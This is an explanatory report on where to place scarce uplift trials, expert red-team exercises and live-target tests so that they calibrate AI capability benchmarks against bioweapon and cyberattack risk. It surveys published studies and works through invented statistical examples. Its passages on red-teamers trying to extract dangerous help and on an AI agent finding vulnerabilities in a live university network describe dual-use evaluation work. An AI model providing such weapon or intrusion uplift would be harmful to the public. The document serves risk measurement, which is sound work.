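# Where to Place Scarce High-Fidelity Studies of AI Capability

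## What are high-fidelity studies, and why does their placement matter?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that gives comparable scores for different AI models. AI developers and government institutes run benchmarks on new models to judge, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Measuring that help directly is slow, expensive and in some cases unethical, so they infer it from a *proxy score*, the model's result on a cheap, repeatable test such as a benchmark.

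A test score does not by itself show how much harm a model could cause. In an essay on biology trials, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. It remained unclear whether o3 would enable a beginner to do anything at a laboratory bench that they could not do without it. Scores can also be too high or too low. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for, which inflates the score. But an AI agent can also fail a task because of a CAPTCHA or a policy refusal that has nothing to do with the ability being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that, in capability testing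 generally, performance varies with the prompt and the examples chosen, so testers can hardly prove that a system is unable to do something dangerous.

### Three kinds of costly test

A *high-fidelity study* is a costly test that closely resembles the real threat. The main kinds are uplift trials, expert red-team exercises and tests on real targets.

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with either an AI model or ordinary resources, usually the internet alone. *Uplift* is how much better people do with the model. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats this difference as an indication of the risk that the model adds to what search engines already offer. A trial can also compare two models. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on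 a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight.

In a red-team exercise, experts play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. Unlike a fixed test, the exercise lets them follow up on whatever looks promising, but it usually produces a judgement rather than a success rate. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that such exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears and rarely include a baseline for what the same people could have done with a search engine. Developers still rely heavily on red-teaming. In an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessment for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that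 Anthropic relied mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts to argue that the model could not replace rare weapons expertise.

A real-target test uses a live system instead of a simulation. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test in which ten security professionals and seven AI agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The agent ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Biology has no obvious counterpart, because attacking a live target would be a crime, so researchers must instead use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

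Even the best of these studies only approximates a real attack, so "high fidelity" is a matter of degree. Participants in a trial may be slow to learn what a model can do. METR notes that 40% of participants in one biology trial never uploaded an image, although the models could have used images to help with troubleshooting. A more patient attacker might get more help from the models.

### Anchoring a benchmark

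Developers release models faster than anyone can run trials on them, so most models would go without if each needed its own. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a regression of uplift on benchmark scores, using models that have already been through a trial, and then forecasting a new model's uplift from its scores alone. Researchers would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast passes a preset level. The METR essay proposes a similar arrangement, with trials perhaps twice a year to validate the benchmarks that developers run in between. It adds the condition that developers must be able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds more risk than expected, which they cannot do for a model whose weights are already public.

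A high-fidelity study used in this way is called an *anchor study* because it fixes one point on the relationship between proxy score and harm potential. Anchor studies calibrate a proxy the way degree marks calibrate a thermometer. With a few in place, evaluators can interpret every later proxy score in terms of harm potential, including scores that fall between the anchors.

Asking experts is a cheaper way to estimate the relationship between benchmark scores and risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes about five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty and has experts estimate, for each one, how likely a given step of an attack would be if that were the hardest task the model could solve. Interpolating between their estimates gives a curve from score to risk without any trials. The paper relies on benchmarks partly on the grounds that evidence from trials and red-teaming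 concerns one model and soon goes out of date.

Verdicts on particular models do seem to go out of date as models improve. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed conversations from a 2025 trial and found that the models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial might well find more uplift. But an anchor study is meant to remain useful after people stop using its model. If a model with a score of 45 gave novices a certain amount of help, the result still links that amount of help to a score of 45, and a stronger model belongs further along the curve. The anchor would be undermined if two models with the same score turned out to give very different amounts of help.

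### A model of the data

Three things decide the result of a high-fidelity study:

**outcome = curve(score) + between-model scatter + sampling error**

In symbols, *yᵢ = f(sᵢ) + uᵢ + eᵢ*, where *yᵢ* is the outcome of study *i*, such as the uplift it measured, and *sᵢ* is the proxy score of the model in that study. The curve *f* gives the average outcome for models with that score. The purpose of anchor studies is to estimate *f*, which is not known in advance.

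*Between-model scatter*, *uᵢ*, covers real differences in harm potential between models that have the same proxy score. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* warns of exactly this: models can look alike on general tests while one of them has improved in a narrow area that matters for a particular threat. Many practical judgements depend on the scatter being small. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company puts the model in the same class of chemical and biological risk as Mythos 5.1, partly because the two differed only modestly across its tests. (It also checked that several weaknesses of the earlier model were still there, which is a sensible precaution against scatter.)

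*Sampling error*, *eᵢ*, is the error in one study's result that comes from its limited number of participants or attempts. It can be very large. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it finished a whole laboratory workflow. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a model that cuts success by about three quarters or one that more than doubles it. Recruiting more people shrinks this error but not the scatter, because a trial with ten thousand participants would still describe only one model.

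### Decision threshold and crossing score

A developer or regulator mostly needs to know where the curve passes one level, the *decision threshold*. This is the level of the high-fidelity outcome at which they would act differently, say by adding safeguards or holding back a release. The *crossing score* is the proxy score at which the high-fidelity outcome is expected to reach that threshold. If *T* is the threshold and *s\** is the crossing score, then *f(s\*) = T*. Because of scatter, a particular model at the crossing score may fall on either side of the threshold.

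Most real thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. Anthropic separates models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon (its CB-1 level) from models that could functionally replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon (CB-2). It placed Mythos 5.1 between the two, "with some uncertainty". Another safety framework sets its thresholds at "material uplift" and names uplift studies as the way to check for it. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the framework never defines how much uplift is material. Without a number for *T*, there is no crossing score to look for, so any worked example has to choose a value for *T*.

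### What a design consists of

A *design* is the choice of which models, scores and conditions to study, and with how many participants.

Researchers choose scores by choosing models, so they are limited to the scores of models that exist and that they can still access. They can't order a model that scores exactly 60 the way an agronomist can apply any dose of fertiliser.

A study's conditions, including who takes part, what task they face and whether the model's safeguards are on, can change the result a good deal. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute. The estimated uplift on the easiest attack was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people, although such estimates were generally not statistically significant. On the harder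 attacks, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. This is a *floor effect*, which occurs when a task is too hard to show differences between models or groups. In the equation, each set of conditions has its own curve, so results from different conditions may not belong on the same one.

Adding participants to a study reduces its sampling error, but under a fixed budget it leaves money for fewer studies, so fewer models can be tested.

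### An invented example

The following case and all its figures are invented, and the later calculations use them too. A benchmark runs from 0 to 100. The high-fidelity study is an uplift trial with novices, 5% of whom succeed at the task with the internet alone. The trial measures how many percentage points that success rate rises when novices also have the model. Action is due at a rise of 15 points, when 20% succeed. The best guess for the crossing score is 60.

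The control rate is close to what Hong and colleagues saw in their internet group, and the METR essay mentions a 15-point rise as the sort of larger effect a future trial might find. Neither source proposes these numbers as a standard. Vaccaro and colleagues would express the same result as a ratio, so 20% against 5% is an uplift of 4. Ratios are convenient for comparing tasks, but they become unstable when hardly anyone in the control group succeeds. When nobody does, the ratio is infinite, while the difference in percentage points stays finite.

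Now suppose the budget covers four trials of equal size. For simplicity, suppose also that the curve is a straight line over the range that matters, rises half a point for each point of benchmark score, and does reach 15 at a score of 60, with no scatter. Each trial can be wrong by up to 4 points in either direction, which is optimistic for trials of realistic size.

One team spends the money on four strong models, with scores of 80, 84, 88 and 92. The true rises are 25, 27, 29 and 31 points, and the trials happen to measure them exactly. The team cannot know that the results are exact, so it has to consider every line that passes within 4 points of all four. One such line rises steeply from 21 at a score of 80 to 35 at a score of 92, and crosses the threshold at a score of about 75. Another is flat at 28 and never crosses the threshold. The team has learned that its four models are dangerous,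 but it knows only that the crossing score is below about 75.

Another team tests models with scores of 40, 50, 70 and 80, and its trials measure the true rises of 5, 10, 20 and 25 points. The permissible lines can tilt only a little because they must pass close to results on both sides of the threshold. The true crossing score is 52 if all four results are 4 points too low and 68 if all are 4 points too high, and every other permissible line crosses between those scores.

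Both teams ran four trials of the same size. If a new model scores 72, the team with the spread-out studies can say that it should be over the threshold, and that a model scoring 50 should be under. The team that studied four strong models can't classify either one, and larger trials wouldn't fix this. Halving the possible error to 2 points would take roughly four times as many participants, and the team could still only place the crossing score between 8 and 70, a range almost four times as wide as the one the other team got from its smaller trials.

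## Where have such studies been placed so far?

Developers, nonprofits, a national laboratory and academic teams have run the existing studies, each to answer its own question. Placing the studies on one axis requires a score that many of the tested models share. For biology, the best candidate is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the set of troubleshooting questions that o3 answered better than most specialists. Human experts average about 0.22 out of 1, and Anthropic has run the test on the models it studied in trials.

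### Novices in the laboratory and on screen

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran what was then the largest trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions. Three of their five tasks make up the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, in this case a harmless one. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

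The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which 5.2% of participants achieved with AI and 6.6% without. Hong and colleagues, who reported the trial, had planned its size around success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Success on single tasks was more common, and the AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though this was just short of statistical significance. The AI group did slightly worse on DNA assembly, where 16% succeeded with AI and 18% without.

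Hong and colleagues fitted a single Bayesian model to all five tasks. It includes a skill level for each participant and a separate difficulty and AI effect for each task, but treats the five AI effects as draws from a common distribution. The estimate for a task with few successes therefore also uses data from the other tasks. On a typical task, AI is estimated to multiply the success rate by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Data from the other tasks raise the estimate for the core sequence to 1.3, even though fewer people completed it with AI than without.

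Hong and colleagues also analyzed how far each person got, regardless of final success. They split four of the tasks into steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of 22 (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17). For each task, they estimated the odds that someone with AI reached a later step than someone without it. The probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

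The 21 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than the count implies. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task also counts at the first three, and the same people attempted several tasks, so a few persistent participants can raise the results for many consecutive steps. Hong and colleagues also decided to use the pooled model only after seeing how few people had finished. Together, the results suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices get started and get further, but they are consistent with anything from no benefit to a roughly 2.6-fold benefit on a typical task.

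A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory used an easier task and far fewer participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees without laboratory experience tried a routine experiment with bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, against one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the AI group would still occur about one time in four. The second attempts are hard to use because experts had coached people who got stuck, and because the control group's reported total of three successes does not match the two that the paper describes. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy, since people could mostly manage it without AI. This is the opposite of the floor effect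 that weakened the Active Site trial.

Gains are much larger when the work is done entirely on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. On the VCT, novices scored 0.05 without AI and 0.28 with it, which is above the expert average. The only benchmark without a gain was a design task for which everyone had received the key research paper in advance.

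The two larger novice studies used overlapping models from the same few months, so the models can hardly explain why one found a large effect and the other almost none. The difference in what the studies measured explains more. Zhang and colleagues measured benchmark scores, so their study shows how much of a model's test performance a novice can get out of it. Novices often didn't get all of it, since the models did better alone on many of the benchmarks. The study can't show whether that performance carries over to laboratory work.

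### Anthropic's trials on successive models

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed an uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. The trial compared two new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In its system card for the models, Anthropic reports average scores of 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 (an uplift of 1.70 times) and 63% with Opus 4 (2.53 times). Every participant made errors that would have made the plan fail.

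Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the higher risk level. This caution looks right because, if the reported spread of 13 points is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6, which extends above 2.8.

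Testing two models in one trial makes them easier to compare, because the task, graders and control group are the same for both. The comparison was still imperfect, since participants used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one. The card's results also give a small reason for caution about proxies. Sonnet 4 scored lower on the VCT than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, but gave more uplift (1.70 times, against 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested in an earlier round). This could be between-model scatter, but with groups this small it could just as well be sampling error.

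In a separate series of trials, experts with PhD-level training write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders score it and count its critical failures, out of a possible 18. In its November 2025 card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports an uplift in score of 1.32 times for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had registered any uplift above 2 as an important signal.

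That last result depends heavily on which control group is used. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and those without AI also did better with more time. Anthropic sensibly compared each model with the control group from its own trial. If it had divided Opus 4.5's score by the control score from the Opus 4 trial, the uplift would have been about 2.4, well over the threshold.

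In April 2026 Anthropic added two models to the series. The ten people using Opus 4.6 wrote protocols that averaged 6.6 critical failures, and the twelve using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. The six people with only internet access did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic would have called the result notable at fewer than 1.8 failures.

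Anthropic did not list this trial among its evaluations of the next two Mythos models. For Mythos 5, in June 2026, it instead compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and found moderate uplift. It also ran an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. Because all the teams had the model, the exercise shows how far AI closes the gap between generalists and specialists, but doesn't measure uplift over the internet. The human evidence on Mythos 5.1 is also limited, and by MCNAIR's estimate may rest on fewer than ten experts.

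### The studies side by side

Hong and colleagues point out that most earlier public studies tested only planning on paper. Two of those, by OpenAI and the research institute RAND, come first in the table below, which also includes the UK cyber trial, METR's pilot and the live university network from the previous section.

| Study | AI models | Users | Outcome and result | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
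| OpenAI, 2024 | One: GPT-4 | 50 PhD-level experts, 50 students | Threat planning on paper: small gains, not significant | Older than the test |
| RAND, 2024 | One per group: two unnamed models | Mixed red teams | Attack plans on paper: no significant difference | Models unnamed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | One per group: Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Novices, 8–10 per group | Acquisition plan: 1.53, 1.70 and 2.53 times the control score | All above 0.22 |
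| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 models | Several at once | 57 novices | Benchmark problems: accuracy from about 5% to 17% | No single score |
| Hong and colleagues, summer 2025 | Several at once | 153 novices | Core laboratory tasks: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | No single score |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, December 2025 | One: o1 | 10 novices | Routine experiment, first attempt: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without | Not reported |
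| Live university network, 2025 | Seven agents | None; ten professionals for comparison | Valid vulnerabilities: best agent second overall | Not relevant |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | One per group: Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, Opus 4.5 | PhD-level experts | Virology protocol: 9.6, 8.4 and 5.8 critical failures | 0.48 for Opus 4.5 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | One per group: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | PhD-level biologists | Virology protocol: 6.6 and 4.3 critical failures | 0.48 and 0.57 |
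| UK cyber trial, 2026 | Frontier models | Novices and technically trained people | Easiest attack: up 18 and 5 points, generally not significant | Not relevant |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | One: Mythos 5 | 10 PhD chemists | Chemical plans: moderate uplift | 0.56 |
| METR pilot, 2026 | One per group: Opus 4.6, Fable 5 | People doing AI research | Eight hours' progress with Opus 4.6 took 4.4 with Fable 5 | Not relevant |
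| Anthropic, later in 2026 | One: Mythos 5.1 | 5 PhD biologists with AI experts | Crop defence: generalists close to specialists | 0.58 |

Nearly every study in the table tests the strongest models of its day. Active Site chose its three model families because they led the biology benchmarks, and Anthropic runs its trials on models it is about to release. Weaker models mostly appear as comparisons, as Sonnet 4 did beside Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 beside Mythos Preview. The Los Alamos pilot is an exception, though perhaps only because research is slow. By the time its results on o1 came out, OpenAI had released o3 and GPT-5.

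However, the frontier moves, so studies of frontier models from different times don't all fall at the same score. No Claude model had scored above 0.43 on the VCT before Opus 4.5, so Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 both lie between 0.22 and 0.43. Mythos Preview reached 0.57. The studies cluster mainly at higher scores, where Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are less than 0.01 apart and the three Mythos models are within about 0.02 of one another.

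Gaps that small mean little, because scores can shift with the way the test is run. After Anthropic updated its procedure for running the VCT in 2026, the score for Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and the score for another model, Opus 5, fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order even though neither model had changed.

No study in the table tested a model at the low end of the axis. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert average on the VCT to comfortably above it within a year, and every Claude model in the table was already above that average. To find out how little help a low-scoring Claude model gave, someone would have to test an old one.

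All the VCT scores in the table are also for Claude models, which come from a single developer. These models are probably similar in how they were trained and how they explain things to users, so the scatter among them may well understate the scatter across the industry. A curve fitted to Claude alone might then look more precise than it should and mislead someone who used it to judge another company's model.

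### Several models in one group

Only two of the biology studies gave one group several models at once, but one of them, the Active Site trial, had by far the most participants of any laboratory study. Zhang and colleagues defend the practice on the ground that a real attacker could consult several models and check one against another. This is a fair argument, because such a study shows what the whole market offered a determined novice at a certain date, which a government might well want to know. However, its result has no single proxy score, so it can't serve as an anchor on a curve.

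Someone could assign the trial a score afterwards, but the score would depend on how they combined the models. Hong and colleagues record that OpenAI's models produced 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three families scored 55, 50 and 40 on the benchmark from the worked example. The average weighted by use is 49.5, while the best available model scored 55. If this trial were the only anchor and the slope of the line were known, choosing 55 over 49.5 would move the estimated crossing score by 5.5 points. Neither choice is obviously right. The weighted average counts text from a weak model that people may have ignored, while using the best model's score assumes that people knew which model to trust.

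The real data are harder to interpret because new models arrived during the studies. In Active Site's trial, "OpenAI's models" covers everything from the GPT-4 series to GPT-5, which arrived on day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived on day 35. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Opus 4 came out halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it. Analysts also can't just compare people who favoured different models, because participants chose for themselves and more capable participants may have chosen differently. Active Site could have randomly assigned each person to one developer's models. That would have produced three separate results, but each would have been based on about 26 people, and the trial already had too few successes with 77.

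### Why the points do not form a curve

Opus 4 appears in four of the studies, which makes it a good test of how much the task matters. It raised novices' scores on an acquisition plan by a factor of 2.53 and experts' scores on a virology protocol by 1.82. It was also one of the models in Zhang and colleagues' study, where accuracy more than tripled, and in the Active Site trial, where completion of the core tasks did not rise at all. The model's VCT score is the same in all four, so a chart of uplift against score would stack four very different heights above one point. (Some of the spread comes from the other models in the last two studies, but that can't explain the gap between Anthropic's own two trials.)

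The studies in the table also report different measures: rubric scores, success rates, hours, critical failures and a ranking. Even two results that both look like ratios can mean different things. Opus 4.5 nearly doubled experts' protocol scores, but according to Anthropic a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and the experts' protocols averaged more than five. One group can therefore score twice as high as another on the rubric even if neither has any successes. The Active Site trial counts only complete successes, so converting one result into the other requires knowing how rubric points translate into finished work.

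Tests on live targets also make it hard to compare models. An agent is a model plus the software that directs it, so a good result on the university network may owe as much to the software as to the model. And once the network's owners repair the weaknesses that one agent found, the next agent faces a harder target. A simulated network stays the same from one model to the next, which makes it better for drawing a curve, even though it is further from the real threat.

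Anthropic's expert series comes closest to a curve, covering five models on what appears to be the same task. Critical failures fall from 9.6 with Sonnet 3.7 to 8.4 with Opus 4 and eventually to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 breaks the trend. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 on the VCT, yet its users averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 users. (The 5.6 comes from the 2026 card; the 2025 card has 5.8 for the same model.) Chance could easily account for this. If individual protocols vary with a standard deviation of two failures, a gap of one between groups of ten is only about one standard error. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days for its 16 hours of work, while the Opus 4.6 group had three.

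A small variation like this changes the crossing score a good deal. If the decision threshold is Anthropic's mark of 1.8 critical failures, a straight line extended through the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview reaches it at a VCT score of about 0.67. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, whose VCT score is almost identical, moves the crossing to about 0.76. Both scores are higher than that of any model in the table.

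## Should studies cluster at the threshold or spread out?

Extending a line beyond the last study magnifies errors in the studies. If Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are equally precise, a line fitted to all three has a standard error at 1.8 critical failures about 2.6 times that of a single study. Statisticians can calculate such figures before collecting data, and the field of optimal experimental design uses them to decide where to measure. It compares designs by their *information*, which is how precisely the expected data would estimate an unknown quantity, so more information means a smaller standard error.

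### What "best" means

The best design depends on what the study is for, and statisticians use letters to name the common criteria. A *D-optimal* design estimates all the curve's parameters together (for a straight line, its height and slope) as precisely as possible. A *c-optimal* design does the same for one chosen quantity, such as the outcome at a score of 60. An *I-optimal* design minimises the average variance of the curve's predictions over a range of scores. Some authors call this *V-optimal*, while others keep that name for an average over a few selected scores. A *G-optimal* design minimises the variance of the curve's least precise prediction.

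A regulator who has to rule on models that score about 60 needs to know the outcome at 60 and little else, so c-optimality is the natural criterion. An institute that wants to interpret every future benchmark score should care more about average or worst-case error. Someone who doesn't yet know where danger begins needs to know the crossing score, which depends on both the height and the slope of the curve.

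### The error of a fitted line

Suppose the curve really is a straight line. There are *k* studies at scores *s₁* to *sₖ*, and each result has the same standard error *σ*, which covers between-model scatter and sampling error together. Write *s̄* for the average of the scores, *ȳ* for the average of the results, and *S* for the sum of squared distances from the average score, *Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²*. Least squares then predicts the outcome at any score *s₀* as

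**ŷ(s₀) = ȳ + b(s₀ − s̄), where b = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)yᵢ / S**

The prediction has two sources of error. The average *ȳ* has variance *σ²/k*. The slope *b* is a weighted sum of the results with weights *(sᵢ − s̄)/S*, and the squares of those weights add up to *1/S*, so its variance is *σ²/S*. The weights themselves add up to zero, which makes the two errors uncorrelated, and their variances simply add:

**variance at s₀ = σ²[1/k + (s₀ − s̄)²/S]**

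The first term depends only on the number of studies. The second comes from extrapolation, and it grows with the square of the distance between *s₀* and the centre of the studies and shrinks as the studies spread out.

In the invented example, suppose there are four trials, each with a standard error of 8 percentage points. (With no scatter, a trial with about 32 people per group would be that precise if 5% of one group and 20% of the other succeeded.) If all four trials are at a score of 60, the standard error at 60 is 8/√4, or 4 points. Trials at 50, 50, 70 and 70 also average 60, so the second term is zero and the standard error is again 4 points. The same is true of trials at 20, 20, 100 and 100, even though each of those models scores 40 points away from the threshold.

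Trials at 20, 30, 40 and 50 do much worse. Their average is 35 and *S* is 500, so the standard error at 60 is 8 × √(1/4 + 25²/500), or 9.8 points. Statisticians express such a loss as *efficiency*. López-Fidalgo and Amo-Salas (2020) explain in *Optimal dose calibration in radiotherapy* that a design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many observations to match the best one. The design with trials from 20 to 50 has an efficiency of one sixth, so it would need 24 trials to match four balanced ones. The team in the first section that tested models at 80, 84, 88 and 92 would have a standard error of 23.6 points at 60 and need about 140 trials.

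If the line is straight, the studies have to be centered on the threshold, but how far they spread doesn't affect precision there. It makes a large difference elsewhere. The true slope is 0.5, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.4 with trials at 50 and 70, but only 0.1 with trials at 20 and 100. At the ends of the range from 20 to 100, the prediction error is 16.5 points with the narrow design and 5.7 with the wide one. For a straight line, the D-, I- and G-optimal designs all put half the studies at each end of the range.

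All this relies on fitting a single curve. The alternative in drug research is to compare doses in pairs. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that this typically requires a larger trial because each comparison uses only the patients on those doses.

### Reading off the crossing score

Finding the crossing score means using the line backwards, from an outcome to a score, which statisticians call inverse prediction or calibration. López-Fidalgo and Amo-Salas study a medical case in which hospitals expose pieces of film to known doses of radiation, fit a curve to the film's optical density, and later use the curve to work out an unknown dose from a new film's density. Separate versions of the G and V criteria for inverse prediction minimise the worst and the average error, respectively, in the dose instead of in the film reading.

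*A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) traces the classical method to a 1939 paper by Eisenhart. The method subtracts the fitted line's intercept from the target outcome and divides by the line's slope. In the terms used here, the estimated crossing score is *s̄ + (T − ȳ)/b*. This estimate is undefined if the slope is zero and very unstable if the slope might be zero.

A common approximation for the standard error of the estimated crossing score divides the standard error of the outcome by the slope, which gives 4/0.5, or 8 score points, for both the narrow and the wide balanced design. This approximation works only when the slope is well known, and the narrow design's slope of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.4, so it is consistent with a flat line. A more careful 95% interval includes every score at which the fitted line is within 1.96 standard errors of the threshold.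 If the estimates equal the true values, that interval runs from 43 to 77 for the wide design. For the narrow design it has no ends, because farther out, the line's uncertainty grows faster than its distance from the threshold.

Four trials at exactly 60 would show whether models with that score are over the threshold on average, but they would not provide a slope. If the average result were 10 points, the team could only conclude that the crossing score was probably above 60. It might be 65 or 95.

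Schürmeyer, Sandig and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Designs for Identifying Effective Doses in Drug Combination Studies*, look for the combinations of two drugs that produce a set level of effect. Because those combinations depend on a curve that hasn't been estimated yet, they choose the design that predicts the effect at those combinations most precisely. In their examples, this works better than the usual fixed grids and fixed mixing ratios. For a straight line with a single threshold, however, the narrow and wide designs tie on this criterion, because both have a standard error of 4 at a score of 60. Anchor studies designed this way would therefore need a separate requirement for the precision of the slope.

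### What happens if the line is wrong

The true relationship is probably not a straight line. The line in the invented example implies that a model scoring 20 would lower the success rate by 5 points, from 5% to zero. A real curve would more likely flatten at low scores, and success rates tend to follow S-shaped curves. Harm may not be proportional to scores either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of a model that fails twice as often on prompts about extremism but may cause far more than twice the harm, because some risks spread through society.

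Suppose the true curve is

**f(s) = 15 + 0.5(s − 60) + 0.005(s − 60)²**

The curve rises from 3 points at a score of 20 to 15 at 60 and 43 at 100. A line fitted to trials at 20 and 100 would on average pass through 23 points at a score of 60, which is 8 too high. With trials at 50 and 70, it would be only 0.5 too high. For any balanced design, the bias at the centre equals the curvature times the average squared distance of the studies from the centre, so doubling the distance quadruples the bias.

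The root mean squared error is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance, so it combines bias and chance error. The table shows it for several designs, each with four trials and a standard error of 8 points per trial.

| Scores studied | Standard error at 60 | Standard error of slope | Bias at 60 with the bent curve | Root mean squared error at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 4.0 | No estimate | 0 | 4.0 |
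| 50, 50, 70, 70 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 40, 40, 80, 80 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 20, 20, 100, 100 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 20, 30, 40, 50 | 9.8 | 0.36 | −2.5 | 10.1 |

The wide design would also give a misleading crossing score. Its line reaches 15 points at a score of 44, and the 95% interval would typically run from about 23 to just under 60. That interval would look reasonably precise but exclude the true value. In this case the error is on the safe side. If the curve levelled off at high scores instead, the error would go the other way, and a developer might clear models that are over the threshold.

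Larger trials don't solve this. Quadrupling the number of participants would halve each trial's sampling error, but the wide design's total error would fall only from 8.9 to 8.2 points because the bias would stay at 8.

### Bias against variance

In 1959 the statisticians George Box and Norman Draper examined what happens when researchers fit a simple polynomial, such as a straight line, to a response that follows a more complicated polynomial. They judged designs by average squared error over the whole range and split this error into variance and bias. They concluded that when the two matter equally, the best design is "very nearly the same as that obtained when variance is ignored completely" (quoted in Azriel, 2021, *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*).

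In the invented example, each design has two trials at each of two scores equally far from 60, and we average the squared error over all scores from 20 to 100. Minimising variance alone puts the trials at 20 and 100, which gives a root mean squared error of 7.4 points under the bent curve. Minimising bias alone puts them at about 37 and 83, which lowers the error to 6.1 points. The error is smallest, at 5.8 points, when the trials are at about 32 and 88. Ignoring bias therefore adds 1.6 points of error here, compared with 0.3 for ignoring variance.

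This is an argument against putting studies at the extremes of the range, but it doesn't support putting every study at the threshold. Trials at 50 and 70 have an average error of 10.6 points over the range, the highest of the four designs, because the slope estimated from them is so imprecise. Box and Draper's reasoning favours a tight cluster only if error at the threshold is all that matters.

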